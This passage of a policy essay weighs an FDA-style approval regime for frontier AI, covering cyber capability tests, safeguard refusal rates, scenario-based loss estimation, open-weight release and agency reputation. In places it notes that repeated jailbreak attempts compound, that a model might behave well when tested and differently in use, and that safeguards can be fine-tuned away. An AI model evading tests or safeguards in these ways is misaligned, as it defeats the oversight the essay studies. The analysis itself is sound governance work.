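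This is strong evidence of capability. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 78 percent on that network, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network was not simply easy. But the institute ran all twelve attempts on the same network, so the result may not hold for others.

This result falls well short of showing actual harm. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. To estimate actual harm, a regulator would also need to know how many criminals would try, how often they would get past the safeguards, how often defenders would stop them and how much harm each break-in would do.

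The only published results are for the safeguards, and they are hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. A regulator worried about theft of the model would also want results with the safeguards off.

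OpenAI also defines its danger threshold by capability, without estimating how much damage would follow. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

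Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't show whether its successor is more dangerous, whereas survival remains a useful endpoint in cancer trials however good the drugs become. Carpenter and Ezell add that training might teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Drug trials don't have this problem because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

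A regulator could still use such a test to require that any model able to break into a network like Zero Energy have safeguards that independent attackers fail to defeat. The result was already useful without any estimate of harm, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). But the safeguard rule would be a precaution, and the regulator could not claim to have weighed measured harms against benefits as the FDA does.

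An experiment closer to a drug trial would compare people who have the model with people who don't. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological attack, and found that the language models of the time, which were far weaker than today's, made little difference. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use a model for mass harm.

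### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* is Carpenter's own attempt to supply the numbers that the harm model lacks. It proposes a cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI disaster, naming the people, places and sequence of events.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have actually occurred.
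4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and begins again with a new one.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the US Treasury sends insurers an imaginary attack scenario each year and asks how much it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Most insurers in the terrorism market have to take part, and at least 90 percent respond. A scenario involving an attack on nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

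However, this precedent supports only half of the proposal. The Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, which corresponds to Yᵢ in the harm model, but not how likely the attack is. For AI, the event rate is the harder of the two to estimate.

The mathematics of *Dark Speculation* divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that, in the paper's phrase, God alone knows. Each new story moves a disaster from the unknown group to the imagined one. An analyst who doesn't write such stories will still think of some imagined disasters, and π stands for the share of their risk that this analyst notices. The analyst's estimate then differs from the underwriters' by

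(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the estimated yearly rate of the imagined disasters and ξ is their average cost. Suppose the underwriters expect a $200 billion disaster once a century, so that λ × ξ is $2 billion a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of this risk will estimate $1.5 billion a year too little.

The figure is too low only relative to the underwriters' estimate, which could itself be wrong. The paper assumes that errors in estimating losses average out to zero, and no real event would reveal a shared bias. Carpenter and his co-authors take the danger of panic seriously, and they keep the storytellers separate from the underwriters so that the underwriters can judge a lurid story to be very unlikely. But their account of how this would calm exaggerated fears assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about the rates of larger disasters. The opposite seems at least as plausible,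 since underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They treat disasters as independent, though a newly discovered flaw could set off a series of attacks, and a power grid failure could spread to financial markets. Publishing the stories might give criminals ideas. A misaligned AI system might even choose a method its overseers had not imagined, which would be a reason to keep some stories secret. The estimate also leaves out any disaster that nobody thinks of.

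The exercise could still be worth the modest expense. A story about a poisoned subway might lead officials to watch laboratory supplies, even if the estimated losses were badly wrong. The estimates would also help an approval agency with H, the size of the harm in the earlier calculation of whether a review is worthwhile, but they would not measure how much a particular model adds to the danger. To decide on a release, the agency would have to combine the estimated losses from a disaster with a test of the model, and nobody has yet established how to convert a score on a test like Zero Energy into a change in λ.

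### After release

Poor tests would matter less if a regulator could reliably undo its mistakes. Even the FDA has less control over a drug once it is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* predicts that recalls of AI will be harder still, because it is difficult to trace which components went into a system.

How easily a model can be withdrawn depends on how the developer releases it. If customers reach it only through the developer's own service, a government can withdraw it faster than any drug, as the sudden freeze on Anthropic's models in 2026 showed. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The developer cannot retrieve those copies or force anyone to install a safer version, and a user with enough hardware can train the safeguards away.

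The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing its weights by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026). The reduced score was still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after the model's release. Removing training material can make a model less dangerous without relying on refusals, but someone else could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the published weights.

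An American approval agency would have had no direct authority over Moonshot's decision. It could forbid American companies to offer the model but could not stop people elsewhere from downloading it. Carpenter and Ezell expect strict rules in one country to encourage some developers to work in another, and they argue that international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because the harm can spread. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for hope, since European countries long had weaker rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe stricter.

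Defenders of approval also argue that frontier models are hard to develop in secret. Training one takes huge amounts of computing power, money and electricity, usually in large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing can notice it even if the developer reports nothing. The expense also keeps the number of leading developers small. Training could become easier to hide, and the number of developers could grow, as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years from now developers could reproduce today's frontier model with an eighth of the computation, perhaps below the reporting threshold. Fine-tuning an existing open-weight model is already much harder to detect.

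A regulator that controlled only the leading models could still gain time, because open-weight models are some months behind. According to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest on December 3 among the open-weight models rated by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not publish those models' weights.

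A review can keep a leading model's abilities from the public only until an open-weight model matches them. If that takes six months, a one-month review delays access by one month, but a ten-month review delays it by only six. For the last four months of the longer review, the public has the open-weight model but not the one with safeguards. A long review might also slow open-weight developers if they train their models partly on the leading model's answers. The delay is most useful if security teams get the new model first and use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable one.

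## Whether a new agency could gain expertise and reputation in time

An AI regulator would need staff who can run and judge tests, and it would need companies, courts and politicians to accept its decisions. The FDA took most of the twentieth century to acquire both. Some people building advanced AI expect it to match human abilities within a few years.

### How the FDA acquired its powers

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect drugs already on the market and remove those that broke the rules, but it did not let them decide which drugs could go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell note one exception, vaccines, for which a 1902 law had already created something like an approval requirement.

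Congress gave the FDA its veto over new drugs after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing whether it was toxic. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles but could seize them only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

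During the 1940s and 1950s, FDA officers increasingly considered whether drugs were effective. So when Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, it was partly writing the agency's existing practice into law.

Other institutions were developing at the same time. The statistician Ronald Fisher set out the logic of randomised experiments in 1935, and Britain's Medical Research Council applied it to patients in a 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. A 1951 American law made many drugs available only by prescription, so doctors controlled who took them. When the FDA had to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts, who assessed more than 3,000 products.

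Carpenter and Ezell estimate that approval regulation took "the better part of a century" to evolve for drugs and at least half a century for medical devices. This may have been much longer than necessary, since Congress waited for a disaster before each big step. An AI regulator would not have to invent the idea of review before sale, but it would still lack an equivalent of the randomised trial. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations piece whose writers include former AI chiefs from two federal agencies, acknowledges this.

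### The argument from short timelines

"'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance that a weaker version, "Minimal AGI", would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026). Their company is trying to build such systems. But if their forecasts are roughly right, an agency that Congress created in 2027 would still be very new when the systems it most needed to judge arrived.

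Combined with Carpenter's theory of reputation, the forecasts suggest an argument against copying the FDA:

1. An approval agency needs deference, meaning that others accept its decisions even when they dislike them.
2. Deference depends on a record of good decisions.
3. Building that record takes many years.
4. AI may become dangerous before those years have passed.

The need for deference is real but easy to overstate, because a government can block a release by force of law, as one did in June 2026. Deference helps an agency get what is harder to compel, such as candid documentation and careful follow-up. Even the FDA gets only some of this, as the many unfinished follow-up studies show. An AI agency with no reputation should expect to get less, so it would be wise to demand the evidence it needs before release.

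The FDA's history also doesn't support the claim that an agency needs a track record before it is given the power to block new products. When Congress gave the FDA that power over new drugs in 1938, the agency had decades of experience in acting against bad products but almost none in approving new ones. It earned its reputation as a gatekeeper by using the power, and the decision that made it famous, its refusal to approve thalidomide, came more than twenty years later.

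How quickly an agency builds a track record depends on how many decisions it makes and whether people can see that they were right. If six developers each submitted three frontier models a year, the agency would make 18 decisions a year and take about two and a half years to reach 46, the number of new drugs the FDA approved in 2025. Good refusals would also be hard to recognise. Birth defects in countries that sold thalidomide showed Americans that the FDA had been right not to approve it. If an AI agency kept a dangerous model off the market everywhere, nobody would see the harm this prevented unless another developer released a similar model.

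If the forecasts of short timelines are right, any institution new to advanced AI would have little time to gain expertise and reputation, including an industry standards body or a court system that has never handled an AI catastrophe. A country that takes these forecasts seriously has a reason to start early and to borrow what it can from existing institutions. It would have a reason to give up on approval only if an alternative could be ready sooner.

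### Who knows how to test a frontier model

The FDA helped set the standards for drug trials, and it could draw on universities and hospitals that did not work for the drug companies. In AI, the leading companies have most of the skilled people and computing power, as well as the unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that outside testers get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by contractors they choose.

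The American counterpart is much weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At $250,000 a year per specialist, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of the center's parent agency has filled in since.

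Some in Congress want to strengthen the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both. The centre also depends partly on industry for its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre.

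AISI has about 200 staff and counts more than 100 of them as technical. Most of its job offers pay £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what a leading AI company can pay. The institute can still attract some people who could earn more elsewhere, such as its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

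Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where they count more than 60,000 government bank examiners as of May 2022. This comparison overstates the shortage. The United States had roughly 4,700 insured banks that year, or about 13 examiners per bank, while 200 people divided among six leading AI developers would be about 33 per developer. Their better argument is that bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each large bank every quarter, while nobody outside an AI company sees anything comparable.

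A regulator can evaluate a frontier model without being able to build one, just as a drug reviewer can evaluate a drug without being able to invent one. But testing for dangerous abilities takes more skill than reading a trial report. If a government team fails to get a model to break into a network, either the model can't do it or the team didn't know how to bring the ability out. An agency with weak testers would tend to mistake its own failure for the model's inability and approve models it should have held back.

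### A veto without a reputation

Events in Washington in 2026 give some idea of what happens when a government blocks AI models before it has a trusted agency. The June order told national-security officials to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The government asks developers for early access to models that reach a secret threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency sets this threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

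The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from June 12 to July 1, and OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes this as licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

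The Cato Institute argues that the government's controls on Anthropic's models are worse than a formal FDA. The controls barred foreigners from using the models even inside the United States, and Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic said that officials had earlier tested the model and assured the company it was safe. The government then relied on verbal evidence that someone had found a way around the safeguards, and produced no expert report. Cato dislikes the FDA, but observes that a licensing agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, tie them to specific risks and let companies appeal.

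Cato is right about procedure, and its criticism suggests a partial answer to the argument from short timelines. An agency needs years to prove its scientific judgement is good, but it can publish its rules and give reasons for its decisions from the first day. The White House did neither, so we can't tell from this episode how companies would treat a new agency that did both. Cato's case is weaker on delay, because a formal review with hearings and appeals could easily have taken longer than the 19 days Anthropic's models were off the market.

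Secrecy also makes it harder to earn a reputation later. The US centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons have to stay secret, but if outsiders can't see any of an agency's work, they can't tell whether its decisions are careful or political.

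Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026).

| Proposal | Main differences |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
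| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Schiff's bill is closest to the FDA's system. The SAFE AI Act would do most to close the gap in expertise, since evaluators who work inside a company can see how it builds and tests a model. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, a year after the period in Legg's forecast ends.

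### Faster routes to authority

Crises can speed up regulation, as they did for the FDA in 1938 and 1962. The security incidents of 2026 have already increased the pressure on governments to regulate AI. After a crisis, legislators can give an agency legal powers within months, but the agency still has to train reviewers. Legislators also tend to focus on the problem they have just seen. The 1938 law dealt with poisonous drugs, but Congress didn't deal with ineffective ones until 1962.

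A new regulator could also rely on the reputation of an established institution. The NSA has credibility on cyberattacks, but a regulator that relied on it would have to accept its secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. This looks like the quickest way to add expertise, and it resembles the FDA's use of the National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s.

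Giving the job to the FDA itself would be less promising. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that the agency treats medical AI much like any other device, although developers can retrain it after approval. One company's chest X-ray software can report 124 findings abroad but is authorised to report only five in the United States. Two doctors with ties to that company wrote the article after the FDA rejected its petition for a different approval route, so they are not neutral. Still, the example suggests that an established agency may apply its existing procedures to a product they don't fit.

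Hassabis has proposed a different kind of regulator, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms pay for and the government supervises. Companies would submit AI models voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Industry money could pay for staff a government agency can't afford, but it would also damage the body's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before the 2008 crisis. The article recommends that only money from neutral sources pay for writing the safety standards, while companies help fund shared testing equipment.

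Britain's experience is the best evidence that a new body can become influential quickly. The government set up AISI in November 2023, and within about three years developers were giving it their models before release and Britain's cyber-security agency was acting on its findings. AISI hired people who already had reputations, including Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team. In September 2026 Leung, its new vice-chair, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

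But AISI has never had to refuse anyone permission to sell a product. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 whether it would get binding powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Companies have less reason to fight an adviser than a regulator that can block a launch, and they may share less information with an institute that could use it to stop them. AISI's technical reputation would help if it ever got a veto, but nobody knows how much of its access it would keep.

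AI could also help a small agency do more. Models can already run many tests and search long records of a model's behaviour for signs of trouble. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, but CNN reported the next month that some employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, an AI regulator's best assistants would come from the companies it was reviewing, and might share the flaws it was trying to find.

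### Learning from mistakes

Carpenter and Ezell put more hope in gradual learning. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as requiring developers to register models and report test results, and use what they learn to decide whether an approval system would work. Drug regulation also began with lighter rules, which applied only after a drug was on sale. Carpenter has also suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments less risky. Different countries could try different rules and compare the results, though developers might then move to the most lenient country.

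This approach works only if the mistakes are survivable, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency reviews 18 models a year and 2 percent of them are dangerous, an average of 0.36 a year. It misses half of the dangerous ones in its first year, a quarter in its second and an eighth in its third. Over three years it would approve an average of 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.315 dangerous models, compared with 1.08 released if nobody reviewed them. Leaving aside any harm from delay, the agency would be worth having even in its first year. But 57 percent of the dangerous models it approved would come in that year, before it had learned much.

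The example also assumes that the agency finds out about its errors. Reporting rules help, because accidents too small to make the news can still reveal a weakness in the tests. They would be most useful if governments introduced them before an approval system, so that the agency had some data during its first and most dangerous year.

### How quickly an agency can lose its standing

An agency's reputation can also shrink, and the FDA has had two bad years. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency, and Peter Marks, its top vaccine regulator, resigned under pressure the next day. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The White House had meanwhile withdrawn its nominee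 for the permanent job after Senate Republicans wavered in their support (AP, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Sara Brenner is now acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026).

A government can evidently remove an agency's leaders and much of its staff within months. It is harder to tell whether the FDA has lost its reputation as quickly. It approved only four fewer new drugs in 2025 than in 2024, and companies still need its permission to sell them. Clearer signs of a damaged reputation would be judges overturning its decisions more often, or doctors and foreign regulators ignoring its warnings, but these could take years to appear.

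A new AI agency would have much less protection from the same treatment. The US centre also lost two directors in 2026. It has no statute of its own, no veto that companies depend on and few published findings that outsiders could cite to defend it.
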